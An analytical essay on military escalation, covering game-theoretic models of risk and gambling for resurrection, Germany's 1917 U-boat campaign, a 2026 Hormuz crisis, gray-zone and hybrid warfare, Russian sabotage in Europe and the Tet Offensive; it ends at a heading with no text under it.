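The Dutch research institute HCSS describes horizontal escalation as a sidestep off the escalation ladder into another place, time or domain. Pape (2026), in *Why escalation favours Iran*, explains why this appeals to weaker parties. A state that can't win on the battlefield can expose more governments, industries and voters to danger, and some of them may press the stronger side to stop.

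Governments don't always know when they are escalating, because the threshold may exist only in the enemy's mind. RAND distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts on purpose but doesn't realize the enemy will see the act as escalation, and from accidental escalation, such as bombing the wrong building.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

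In a nuclear crisis, the highest levels of escalation are disastrous for both sides, so a threat to escalate that far on purpose is hard to believe. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was a "threat that leaves something to chance." For example, a government can send warships toward a blockade line, knowing that a nervous captain might start a war neither side wants. It only has to create that risk and refuse to be the one who ends it, without threatening to start the war itself.

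Suppose a government gains V if its opponent gives way, gets 0 if it gives way itself, and loses D if there is a war. If standing firm leads to war with probability r and otherwise makes the opponent give way, its expected payoff is (1 − r)V − rD, which is positive only when r is less than V/(V + D). With V = 10 and D = 90, the government should accept a risk of war of up to 10%. An opponent with the same D but a V of 30 should accept up to 25%. If standing firm carries a 15% risk of war, the opponent should therefore stand firm but the government should not, even if the government has the better army.

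In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) found that in crises of this sort, more resolved actors generally take greater risks and do better. They also think that treating a crisis purely as a contest of nerves may leave out too much, since states use limited means of coercion that affect the political outcome as well as the risk. A naval blockade, for instance, might lead to a clash, but even without one it costs the other side money every day.

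### Gambling for resurrection

The people who decide whether to escalate may have different interests from those who will suffer if it goes wrong. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) treat this as a problem of delegation, in which citizens leave decisions about war to a head of state who knows much more about the situation than they do.

Suppose a war is going badly. Settling now is worth 0 to the country, victory is worth 100, and fighting on costs 2 whatever happens. Defeat would cost a further 60. If the chance of victory is p, fighting on is worth

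100p − 60(1 − p) − 2 = 160p − 62,

which is positive only when p is above 38.75%. The country should settle unless it has about a 39% chance of winning.

For a leader who will lose office after anything short of victory, a settlement is as bad as a crushing defeat, so the loss of 60 from defeat drops out of the leader's calculation. Fighting on is worth 100p − 2 to the leader, which is positive whenever the chance of victory, p, is above 2%. At a 20% chance, the leader expects to gain 18 by continuing, while the country expects to lose 30. If the loss from defeat doubled to 120, the country would need about a 55% chance of victory to justify fighting on, but the leader would still need only 2%.

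Voters can't easily solve this by punishing leaders who lose wars, because fear of that punishment makes a failing leader gamble. The incentive to gamble depends on whether a worse defeat brings a worse punishment. A leader who can retire after a poor settlement but expects to be executed after a severe defeat has a strong reason to settle. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of partly repressive regimes are especially likely to gamble, since they can expect exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. Imperial Germany was one of his main cases.

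### Germany's submarine decision, 1917

By the winter of 1916–17, Germany was stuck on the Western Front and short of food because of the British blockade. Under the customary rules, a submarine had to stop a merchant ship and let the crew leave before sinking it, which exposed the submarine to gunfire. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking ships without warning, including neutral ones. Germany had tried this in 1915 but backed down after American protests.

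In a memorandum of December 22, 1916 (published in English by the Naval History and Heritage Command), Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty staff, argued for trying again. He predicted that submarines would sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to ask for peace within five months. He also expected them to frighten away at least two fifths of neutral traffic, reducing shipping to and from Britain by about 39%. Cheshire Roll's *Germany's submarine campaign 1917* traces the 600,000 tons to a study that Richard Fuss made in February 1916. That same month, ten experts from finance, commerce, mining and agriculture were asked about the likely effects, and all ten expected Britain to seek peace within about six months, according to a 1918 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past.

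Holtzendorff knew the campaign might bring the United States into the war, and he thought Germany should try to avoid that. But he believed a war lasting past the autumn of 1917 would exhaust everyone and ruin Germany. At a meeting with the Kaiser at Pless on January 9, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had long opposed the campaign, gave way to the military leaders and called it Germany's last card. Holtzendorff reportedly promised the Kaiser that not one American would land on the Continent.

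The campaign began on February 1, and at first it went better than Holtzendorff had forecast. Submarines sank about 520,000 tons of shipping in February, 560,000 in March and 860,000 in April, and averaged about 650,000 tons a month from February to June. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* describes alarm in London, where some feared that the Allies would collapse in 1918.

Britain nevertheless kept fighting. Holtzendorff had predicted the sinkings correctly but misjudged how the British would respond. They plowed up pasture to grow grain, got more flour from each ton of wheat, and reduced less important imports, so they could manage with fewer ships. In May they also began sailing merchant ships in convoys with naval escorts. Twenty ships sailing separately give a submarine twenty chances to meet one, but a group of twenty takes up so little of the ocean that the submarine usually meets none.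 A submarine that did find a convoy seldom had time to sink more than one or two ships. Convoys lost fewer than one ship in a hundred, and by September monthly sinkings had fallen to about 350,000 tons.

Germany almost certainly knew about convoys, which had been used for centuries. Its planners erred by calculating the effect of their own move as if the enemy would carry on much as before.

The United States broke off relations with Germany on February 3. Germany had also offered Mexico an alliance, an attempt at horizontal escalation that became public on March 1 and made Americans angrier. Congress declared war on April 6, and about two million American soldiers had reached France by the end of the war. American money mattered sooner than the soldiers did. Britain had been running short of ways to pay for American goods, and in November 1916 the Federal Reserve Board had discouraged banks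 from making more unsecured loans to the Allies. After the United States entered the war, its Treasury lent the money.

Germany also escalated just before its position improved. The Russian tsar abdicated nine weeks after the meeting at Pless, and Russia left the war a year later. Nobody can know whether Germany would have won or got a tolerable peace by waiting. Germany signed an armistice on November 11, 1918, a day after the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands.

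This is weaker evidence for the theory of gambling for resurrection than it seems. *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader 2026* (2026) notes that the navy's estimates made American entry seem irrelevant to many of the decision-makers. People who thought victory was nearly certain would have put its probability well above both the 2% and 39% thresholds, and would have made the same choice with only the country's interests in mind. Overconfidence can therefore explain much of the decision without selfish motives. Bethmann Hollweg fits the theory a little better, because he had serious doubts and agreed anyway, though he was also giving in to generals he could not control.

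### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the same day. Iran could not match them in the air. It fired missiles and drones at targets in at least nine countries by Pape's count, most of which hosted American forces, and within days it declared the Strait of Hormuz closed.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that about 25% of the world's seaborne trade in crude oil and petroleum products passed through the strait in 2025. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for March reported that flows through the strait had fallen from around 20 million barrels a day to almost nothing, and described this as the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from $72 a barrel on the eve of the war to $118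 at the end of March.

Iran did this even though American forces destroyed most of its conventional navy. It still had missiles, drones, mines and small boats, and it did not have to stop every ship. The Congressional Research Service points out that threats alone can nearly close the strait if shipowners decide a voyage is not worth the risk.

The move was foreseeable. The US military had rehearsed a crisis over a similar strait in its 2002 Millennium Challenge exercise, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly warned President Trump before the war that Iran might close this one, but he expected Iran to give in before doing so.

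Iran had lost its leader and most of its navy, but for a while widening the war seemed to have won it good terms. In a memorandum signed on June 17, the United States agreed to end the naval blockade of Iran it had begun in April and to let Iran sell oil. Iran promised its best efforts to give merchant ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) adds that a final deal was to lift all American sanctions and include a $300 billion plan for reconstruction and development.

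They lasted about three weeks. Tankers began using a southern route near Oman that Iran did not control, and Iran attacked them. The United States bombed Iran again, and Trump declared the agreement over on July 8. The blockade resumed the following week. The United States was now restricting Iran's trade while Iran restricted its neighbors' trade. In August, Washington added a much harsher sanctions campaign.

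The Americans and their partners also found ways around the closure. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026) describes small tankers that cross with their tracking systems off and then transfer their oil to larger ships on the other side. In mid-October, preliminary estimates put oil flows through the strait, including these transfers, at about 82% of the pre-war level. Iran responded with more attacks. A British maritime monitoring center recorded 53 attacks in and around the strait from March through September, then 31 in October and about 19 in the first 18 days of November. The increase suggests that Iran had to work harder to keep up the pressure than in March, when a few attacks and a warning had been enough.

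Widening the war also brought in participants with their own aims. In September the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, seized the coast beside the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. They closed the strait to ships linked to Saudi Arabia, which added to the pressure on oil supplies. But they reportedly agreed not to attack American ships, which protected the Houthis more than it helped Iran.

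By September the Congressional Research Service was calling the conflict a war of attrition. Iran's economy was increasingly in danger. American operations had cost $38 billion by August 1, and an April estimate suggested that the United States had already used more than half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) reported in mid-November that talks were frozen, with each government waiting for the other to tire. Iran had avoided a quick defeat but had not recovered its trade.

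### How often escalation rescues the losing side

No one seems to have established a reliable success rate for escalation by the losing side. Pape's argument rests on two precedents, Vietnam and Kosovo, which ended in opposite ways. Simply counting wins and losses would also mislead, because governments often escalate when they are already desperate. Alexander Downes found in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that states in long, costly wars of attrition are especially likely to turn to attacks on civilians. If most of them went on to lose, that would not prove escalation hurt them, since they might have lost anyway. A useful study would compare them with states in equally bad positions that did not escalate, but such pairs are hard to find.

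Escalation can fail because a richer opponent usually has more ships, money and allies to bring to any new level or arena. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO planned three days of air strikes on 51 targets. Serbia answered by driving more than a million Kosovar Albanians from their homes, which strained European governments and the alliance. NATO kept bombing, for 78 days in all, and prepared nearly 40,000 ground troops. Serbia, also under pressure from Russia, gave way.

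Escalation can also make the stronger side care more about winning. In the crisis formula, a government with V = 10 and D = 90 should accept a 10% risk of disaster. If an atrocity or an attack on its ships raises its V to 30, it should accept 25%. Germany's attacks on American ships had this effect on the United States in 1917. The losing side does best when it can raise the stronger side's costs without making victory seem more important, which is difficult when those costs include deaths.

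The stronger side may still decide that the contest isn't worth it. Being able to respond at every level of escalation helps a government only if it is willing to bear the consequences. Two weeks into the Iran war, Pape advised the United States to accept a limited loss, because he thought the political damage would keep growing even if U.S. forces won most of the fighting.

### What escalation does to an advantage in skill

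The formula V/(V + D) has no term for how well either side fights. An army that has lost nine battles out of ten will probably lose the next one, but it might do well in a crisis where both sides face a 15% chance of catastrophe and the better army has less at stake. Widening a war can also make fighting skill matter less, since the result may come to depend on how long voters will put up with expensive fuel. A side that was winning through skill then has to compete on risk and endurance, where it may have no advantage.

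This supports the stronger claim, that intelligence offers little advantage in open conflict, more than anything in poker does. It doesn't prove the claim, because good judgment also helps in contests of risk and endurance. Each government has to estimate how much the other cares and how long it can last, and the German navy's confident calculations show how much harm a bad estimate can do. Skill can also reduce the danger itself.

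In early 1917 the British Admiralty thought it had far too few escorts for convoys, partly because official figures showed about 2,500 ships arriving in British ports every week and as many leaving. Commander Reginald Henderson, who worked on protecting the coal trade to France, went through the shipping records and found that the figures included every small coastal vessel. Only about 20 ocean-going ships arrived and 20 left each day, few enough for the navy to escort.

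## Gray-zone, hybrid and unrestricted warfare

A government can avoid open escalation by taking *gray-zone* action, which is hostile but kept below the level that would bring an armed response. Examples include cutting an undersea cable, crowding disputed waters with fishing boats, and paying a stranger to burn down a warehouse. In *Mastering the Gray Zone*, a 2015 study for the US Army War College, the political scientist Michael Mazarr adds that a gray-zone campaign uses mostly nonmilitary tools and moves toward its goal gradually, over years if necessary.

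### How small steps add up

Schelling compared the method to a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami tactics because the aggressor takes one thin slice at a time.

Suppose a state values a bay it owns at 100 and would lose 30 by fighting a war. It would fight a neighbor who tried to seize the whole bay. But if the neighbor takes only a twentieth of it, worth 5, the state would lose more by fighting than by giving up that slice, so it only protests. The same reasoning applies to each later slice. After twenty slices the state has lost the whole bay, though no single seizure was worth a war.

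A government would fight over the first slice if it knew that nineteen more were coming and that fighting would prevent them. Usually it doesn't know. If it puts the chance of a full campaign at q, and otherwise expects to lose only the first slice, fighting saves an expected 100q + 5(1 − q). That exceeds the loss of 30 from a war only when q is above about 26%. By the time the pattern is obvious, there may be too little left to justify fighting. After 15 slices the rest of the bay is worth 25, so a war that could protect only the remainder would lose more than it saved.

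Nuclear threats help the aggressor by raising the defender's losses from war above 30, which lets the aggressor safely take larger slices. The defender's best answer is a response that makes it lose less. If a coast guard ship could block the aggressor at a loss of 3 to the defender, even the first slice would be worth resisting.

### Law, blame and allies

The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself against an "armed attack," but many gray-zone actions may not qualify. Mazarr cites a 1980s ruling in which the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua's meddling in El Salvador did not justify force in self-defense. If an aggressor stays below the threshold of an armed attack, the victim has no clear legal right to respond with force.

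The victim may also not know whom to retaliate against. If retaliation gains the victim 5 when it hits the real culprit but loses it 20 when it hits an innocent government, the victim should be more than 80% sure before acting. An attacker only needs to create enough doubt to keep the victim below that figure. Members of an alliance also differ in their interests and tolerance for risk, so a case that convinces one government may not convince another. Mazarr thinks this makes a serious joint response to any one small step by the attacker very unlikely.

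### Four influential texts

Western discussion of these methods draws on four texts that people often treat as describing the same thing. *Unrestricted Warfare* (Qiao and Wang, 1999) goes furthest. Qiao and Wang, two Chinese air force officers, believed that the Gulf War of 1991 had ended an era in which armies alone decided wars. In their view, a state would now use any means, military or non-military, lethal or non-lethal, to make an enemy accept its interests. They counted currency speculation, computer hacking and the gas attack on the Tokyo subway as early forms of this new war. Qiao told a Chinese newspaper that the first rule of unrestricted warfare was that "there are no rules, with nothing forbidden." He added that strong countries make the rules, while rising ones break them and look for loopholes.

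The Chinese army's publishing house issued *Unrestricted Warfare*, which suggests that some army leaders approved of it. The book is still a poor guide to Chinese plans. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing found it very abstract, with no concrete advice on strategy or tactics.

In *Conflict in the 21st Century* (2007), the American analyst Frank Hoffman used *hybrid war* for something more violent, in which one side combines conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime on the same battlefield, sometimes within the same unit. His model was Hezbollah, which fought Israel in the summer of 2006 after studying the weaknesses of Western-style armies. Hoffman later conceded that his definition left out nonviolent methods, such as economic pressure and planted newspaper stories. NATO nevertheless adopted the word for Russia's actions in Ukraine, and "hybrid" now often means what Mazarr calls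 gray-zone. Mazarr keeps the terms separate because hybrid fighters are trying to win a war, while gray-zone campaigners want to achieve their aims without one.

The fourth text is an article that General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, published in a Russian military newspaper in February 2013. In Robert Coalson's translation, published by HuffPost, Gerasimov argues that the line between war and peace is blurring and that nonmilitary methods have in many cases become more effective than weapons. He writes that a state can use special forces and its enemy's internal opposition to create a front across the enemy's whole territory. The state uses open force late in the conflict, mainly to complete its success.

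### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

A year later Russia seized Crimea, and many Western officials and journalists read the article as the plan for it. They called it the Gerasimov doctrine, a name coined by Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia who had posted the translation on his blog and wanted a catchy title. Galeotti (2018) retracted the name, noting that even in his original post he had called it "a placeholder" and warned that "it certainly isn't a doctrine."

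*The Gerasimov Doctrine*, published in Berlin Policy Journal, explains that Gerasimov was describing what he took to be a Western way of war. Russian leaders believed that the United States had secretly organized the Arab Spring and the earlier uprisings in former Soviet states. Gerasimov's own article supports this reading. Its examples include the Western intervention in Libya, and it ends by quoting a Soviet theorist who held that every war has its own logic and that no template will fit, which suggests that Gerasimov was not proposing one.

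Galeotti sees most Russian interference as opportunistic and often contradictory, with individual agents devising schemes under a broad vision set by the Kremlin. He was less reliable about Russia's aims. In the same essay he saw no signs of further territorial ambition, but Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022.

### Crimea, 2014

In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia took over Crimea's parliament, its airports and the approaches to Ukrainian bases. Russia denied that they were Russian. Ukraine's president had just fled, and the new government in Kyiv did not order its troops to fight. The denial had to create doubt for only about three weeks, until Russia annexed the peninsula on March 18. In April, President Putin acknowledged that Russian troops had been there.

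The seizure of Crimea better fits what the political scientist Daniel Altman calls a *fait accompli*, a sudden, limited grab that leaves the defender to accept the loss or start a bigger fight. It was far too large to count as a slice. Galeotti considers the operation efficient but hardly new, since armies have long hidden their identity, cut enemy communications and lied about it.

Russia then tried to repeat its success in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, with a mixture of nationalists, mercenaries and gangsters who were harder to control. In July 2014, Russian-backed forces shot down a Malaysian airliner with a Russian-supplied missile, killing 298 people, and within weeks the European Union imposed much tougher sanctions. By the end of 2015, although Russia held Crimea, Mazarr judged that it was almost certainly worse off economically, militarily and diplomatically than before its campaign.

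Mazarr also warned that a state whose gray-zone campaign stalls may escalate if it regards the goal as vital. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits that warning, since eight years of proxies, propaganda and economic pressure had not brought the country back under Moscow's influence. By then the Ukrainian army was much stronger than it had been when it stood aside in Crimea in 2014.

### The South China Sea

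China claims most of the South China Sea, parts of which Vietnam, the Philippines and other neighbors also claim. Its methods come closer to pure salami tactics than Russia's do. It crowds disputed waters with fishing fleets and coast guard ships and places oil rigs there, and its construction companies have built islands by pouring millions of tons of sand and concrete onto reefs. The American navy could probably have stopped any of this by force, but no president wanted to start a war over an oil rig or a platoon on a reef.

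China physically controls its new islands but has fared poorly in law. Building an island on a submerged reef does not create rights to the surrounding sea. In 2016 an international tribunal, in a case brought by the Philippines, rejected China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. China ignored the ruling. Mazarr had predicted that the other claimants would never formally surrender, and that they might build up their own coast guards and publicity campaigns until the two sides reached a stalemate.

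China's pressure also brought a stronger opponent, the United States, closer. The Philippines had sent American forces home from their large bases in the early 1990s, but in 2023 it gave them access to four more sites, for a total of nine. China is much stronger than the Philippines, so this case also counts against the idea that only the weak use gray-zone methods. Mazarr does call them strategies of relative weakness, but he is comparing their users with the United States.

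### Sabotage in Europe, 2024 to 2026

Since Russia invaded Ukraine, it has been the main suspect in a long series of fires, explosions, cable cuts and drone flights in the countries that support Kyiv. CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* found that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, has published two sets of figures. The earlier set comes from Edwards and Seidenstein's *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), and this section takes its totals from UNN, a Ukrainian news agency. The later set comes from a November 2026 paper, described in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2025) cites another, stricter count.

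| Count | What it covers | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISS, August 2025 | Sabotage | 2024 | 33 |
| IISS, August 2025 | Sabotage | 2025, up to the report | 11 |
| Small Wars Journal | Sabotage, including attempts | January to June 2025 | 4 |
| IISS, November 2026 | Hybrid activity | November 2024 to March 2025 | 55 |
| IISS, November 2026 | Hybrid activity | September to December 2025 | 61 |
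| IISS, November 2026 | Hybrid activity | August and September 2026 | 25 |

The IISS must have changed what it was counting, because it found 11 incidents in more than half a year and 55 in an overlapping five months. Only counts that use the same definition can show a trend. By the IISS's later definition, sabotage rose 16% in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives rose from 4 to 11. Arson also grew from 7% to 16% of all recorded incidents, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. Russia therefore seems to have done slightly less overall while choosing more dangerous methods. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that Dragonfly, a private intelligence firm with its own counting method, found a 62% increase in hybrid attacks.

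Russian officers now carry out few of these attacks. After 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. By Dragonfly's count, officers were responsible for 64% of incidents before 2022 but less than 10% since 2024. Russia now gives most of the work to people it recruits online, often petty criminals, some of whom don't know what is in the packages they carry. The expulsions left Russia with less skilled agents but made it harder to prove who had sent them.

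### How firmly investigators can blame Russia

The evidence is weakest at sea. Since October 2023, several ships have damaged cables and pipelines in the Baltic, mostly by dragging their anchors. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, thinks this has happened too often for bad weather or poor seamanship to be the only explanation, but Russia denies involvement. Finnish authorities seized the tanker *Eagle S*, suspected of cutting a power cable between Finland and Estonia on Christmas Day 2024. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the charges against three of its officers without reaching a verdict, because the damage had occurred outside Finnish territorial waters.

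Suspicion can also fall on the wrong party. When explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, many Western commentators blamed Russia, but German prosecutors later sought the arrest of Ukrainians.

Drone incursions sometimes leave doubt about their purpose or about who sent the drones. About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of September 9, 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Their origin was clear, but Russia denied targeting Poland. Two weeks later, drones closed Copenhagen's airport for nearly four hours, and the Danish prime minister could say only that she did not rule out Russian involvement.

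Governments have become more willing to name a culprit. In August 2026 someone tried to attack a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport with a drone. By September 1, Germany had accused Russia and moved to close its consulate in Bonn and its cultural center in Berlin. Poland blamed Russian intelligence for an arson attack on a Starlink satellite station near Warsaw, and in October Turkey detained 85 members of a gang linked to it. In November, Estonia announced that it would close every border crossing with Russia after a suspected plot against a drone manufacturer. In September, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had rejected the whole idea of a hybrid war.

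### Old practices and new labels

Critics object that the labels are vague and the practices old, as the strategy writer Adam Elkus did about the gray zone in 2015. Greek city-states sponsored militias and subversion in each other's territory, and the Soviet Union had a standard term, "active measures," for its mixture of deniable sabotage and propaganda. A label that covers trade policy, cyberattacks and soldiers in disguise gives a government little guidance. Clingendael, a Dutch institute, adds that Western analysts projected their own concept of hybrid warfare onto Russian military thinking and may have prepared for the wrong threat as a result.

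In *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*, Mazarr (2015) replied that Elkus was right on both points, "but only to a degree." His longer study gives three reasons to pay attention to old methods now: China, Russia and Iran were using them heavily, tools such as cyberattacks and large coast guards were fairly new, and open war had become so expensive that ambitious states would look for substitutes.

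The last of these reasons is less convincing now. Mazarr expected gray-zone campaigns to be the dominant form of rivalry between states for decades, but Russia has since invaded Ukraine, and the United States and Israel have gone to war with Iran. His narrower point is more convincing, because a government facing a series of small provocations has to decide how to treat the series whether or not it is called a gray-zone campaign.

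### When gray-zone pressure works

These methods have worked best when the aggressor could take something and keep it. Russia could hold Crimea and China could build artificial islands without the consent of the countries that objected. Sabotage in Europe can succeed only if other governments change their policies, and so far they have not. The IISS found no significant reduction in military aid to Ukraine. European defense spending rose by around 12% in 2024 and again in 2025, though the open war in Ukraine and American demands probably contributed more to that than the sabotage did.

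Mazarr suspects that gray-zone campaigns face a dilemma, because one powerful enough to achieve much will also be noticeable enough to provoke a response. Russia's campaign in Europe has arguably provoked a response without achieving much, since it has led to consulate closures but has been too weak to stop a shipment of shells. Yet Europe has not deterred it, according to the IISS. Recruits found online cost Russia little, so the campaign can be worthwhile even if most attacks fail.

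Low-paid recruits are also bad at judging how far they can go without crossing a threshold. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer, sees growing signs of lethal intent, or at least a growing chance that one of these attacks will kill someone. In July 2024 a parcel containing an incendiary device caught fire at a cargo center in Leipzig. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later told parliament that a plane could have crashed if the parcel had ignited in the air.

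## The Tet Offensive and political victory after military defeat

Russian sabotage has not changed European policy on Ukraine. North Vietnam had more success with the United States in 1968. Its Tet Offensive failed militarily, but President Lyndon Johnson changed course on the war two months after it began. The offensive, named after the Vietnamese lunar New Year, has become the standard example of a side losing on the battlefield and gaining politically, though historians disagree about how much of the gain the battle caused.

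### The attack and its losses

In 1967, communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, were fighting the South Vietnamese government and nearly half a million American troops. The war was deadlocked, American bombing was wrecking the North's economy, and leaders in Hanoi saw that they might eventually lack the resources to affect events in the South. Some wanted negotiations or a return to guerrilla tactics. Lê Duẩn, the head of the Communist Party, wanted a decisive attack on the cities, and his faction arrested hundreds of its opponents. The planners hoped simultaneous attacks would set off a popular uprising, lead South Vietnamese soldiers to desert, and bring down the government in Saigon.

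About 80,000 communist fighters attacked on January 30 and 31, 1968, when most South Vietnamese soldiers were on holiday leave. They struck more than 100 towns and cities, including 36 of the 44 provincial capitals. According to Hagopian's *The “Frustrated Hawks,” Tet 1968, and the Transformation of American Politics*, a Viet Cong team got into the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon and held part of them for six hours. The Americans and South Vietnamese recovered most places quickly but took about a month to retake Huế, the old capital, where communist forces executed thousands of civilians and prisoners.

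The uprising never came, and no South Vietnamese unit changed sides. In the first phase, which lasted until late March, South Vietnam lost about 5,000 soldiers killed, and the Americans and their other allies lost about 4,100. The American and South Vietnamese governments claimed to have killed more than 45,000 of the enemy. A North Vietnamese source gives almost the same number of dead, 45,267, but for all three phases of the offensive, which resumed in May and August. The wartime claim was therefore probably too high for the first phase. The attackers held none of the cities, and by either count they lost far more people than the defenders.

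### From the battlefield to Johnson's speech

In November 1967, shortly before the offensive, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, said that the enemy was "unable to mount a major offensive" and that the end was coming into view. His speech was part of a government publicity campaign against the idea that the war was a stalemate. After these assurances, even a failed offensive embarrassed the administration, because it showed that the enemy could still launch one.

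The generals then made their victory harder to believe by asking for more troops. At the end of February, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, brought back a request for 206,756 more, which would have raised the ceiling to 731,756, according to *This Day In History*. Charlie Company's *Troop Request* puts the cost at $10 billion in fiscal 1969 and another $15 billion in 1970, during one of the most severe monetary crises of the period. Wheeler's report presented the troops as a vital military need and did not mention rebuilding the country's strategic reserve. Westmoreland later wrote that Wheeler had hidden the truth to force Johnson to deal with the reserve.

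Johnson asked Clark Clifford, his incoming secretary of defense, to review the request. On March 4, Clifford's task force advised sending 22,000 men and deciding on the other 185,000 later, depending on events. Clifford's questions to the Joint Chiefs had a larger effect, because he learned that even half a million more troops might not be enough to win. The New York Times revealed the request on March 10. Two days later, Wheeler (1968) warned Westmoreland by telegram of substantial opposition in Congress to any further deployment. The same day, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, won more than 40% of the vote against Johnson in New Hampshire's Democratic primary.

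On March 31, Johnson announced he was restricting the bombing of North Vietnam and seeking a negotiated settlement. He promised only about 13,500 more support troops and ended by saying he would not run for another term.

The speech limited the American effort but did not end the war. *Mueller on Iraq* quotes a passage by the political scientist John Mueller saying that nearly 20,000 American soldiers had died by the time of Tet. The total eventually passed 58,000, so about two thirds of the deaths came afterward. North Vietnam still had to win on the ground. It suffered more than 100,000 casualties, by its own estimate, in its next great offensive in 1972. It took Saigon only in 1975, with a conventional army, after the American troops had left.

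### What the polls show

Gallup's surveys support part of the common claim that Tet turned the American public against the war. The figures below come mainly from Hagopian and from Digital History's *Public Opinion and the Vietnam War*.

| Gallup measure | Earlier in 1967 | Just before Tet or as it began | After the first attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending troops was a mistake | 47% (October) | 45% (December) | 46% (February), 53% (August) |
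| Approve of Johnson's handling of the war | 27% (August) | 39% | 26% |
| Approve of Johnson as president | about 40% | 48% | 36% |
| Call themselves "hawks," who want to step up the war | no figure | 60% (February 1–6) | 41% |

The share of Americans who called the war a mistake barely changed in the first weeks after the Tet Offensive began. Newport and Carroll point out in *Iraq Versus Vietnam* that people who called it a mistake already outnumbered those who didn't in October 1967, but became a majority only in August 1968. Hagopian adds that opinion had been changing faster before Tet. The share rose by 13 points in the ten months to December 1967, or 1.3 points a month, and by 8 points in the next eight months, or 1 point a month.

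Johnson's ratings fell sharply, but approval of his handling of the war fell only to its level of the previous August. The publicity campaign of late 1967 had probably won him some support, which Tet then took away.

The best evidence that Tet changed minds is the fall in the number of hawks. Their number peaked just after the attacks began, when many Americans wanted to hit back. In February, according to History News Network's *Did Public Opinion Really Shift After Tet?* (2005), 53% wanted to fight harder even if that might bring in the Soviets or the Chinese, and only 24% wanted to scale the war back. Within weeks the number of hawks had fallen by about a third. Public opinion changed a good deal on what to do next, but little on whether the war had been a mistake.

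Mueller proposed a simpler explanation for the long decline. He found that support for the war dropped by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold (quoted in Miller 2007). By that rule, support falls as much when casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000 as when they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Nearly 17,000 Americans died in 1968, which almost doubled the total number of American deaths. If other casualties rose at the same rate, support should have fallen by about 4 points. The share of people who said that the war was not a mistake fell by 7 points, from 46% in December 1967 to 39% in February 1969. That leaves 3 points for Tet and everything else that happened that year, which is within ordinary sampling error.

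Johnson may also have misread the New Hampshire vote. Hagopian cites an analysis by Richard Scammon and Ben Wattenberg, who found that most of McCarthy's voters were hawks who thought Johnson was not escalating fast enough. If Johnson took them for a peace movement, he would have overestimated the demand for withdrawal. But his advisers also had reasons unrelated to polls for turning down the request for more troops, including the expense and the chiefs' inability to promise a victory.

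### The argument over the press

Westmoreland blamed journalists for turning a communist defeat into what he called a psychological victory. Peter Braestrup, who had covered the war for the Washington Post, made a more careful case in his book *Big Story*. In *Did U.S. Media Provide Fair and Accurate Coverage of the Tet Offensive?*, Bartl and McMahon quote his judgment that crisis journalism had rarely "veered so widely from reality." Braestrup blamed the pressures and habits of the profession more than political bias.

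Walter Cronkite, the country's most trusted news anchor, told viewers on February 27 that he could foresee only stalemate and a negotiated settlement. He underestimated how badly the attackers had suffered, but his report forecast the war better than Westmoreland's speech three months earlier.

The press may have described the battle badly without changing many minds. In *The Uncensored War*, the media scholar Daniel Hallin argued that coverage of Tet rallied Americans behind the war effort, according to a Los Angeles Times review. Hallin also found that the news media stayed close to official views throughout the war, and that administrations lost control of the news partly because officials disagreed among themselves. On that account, reports of officials' quarrel over 206,000 troops may have done more damage than pictures of the embassy.

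Critics of the press could reply that journalists had started the decline before Tet. Pach, in *The US News Media and Vietnam*, describes a front-page New York Times article and a CBS report that both called the war a stalemate in August 1967. This claim is harder to rule out because we can't know how support would have changed without those reports, but a later study counts against it. Scott Althaus of the University of Illinois told Chamberlain in an interview that support had fallen at a fairly steady rate in every American war since 1950. He found that Tet had little effect on support for the Vietnam War, and that television showed less graphic combat in Vietnam than newsreels did in the Second World War and Korea. If support falls in all long wars, the reporting of one of them can't be the main cause.

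### Did Hanoi plan the political effect?

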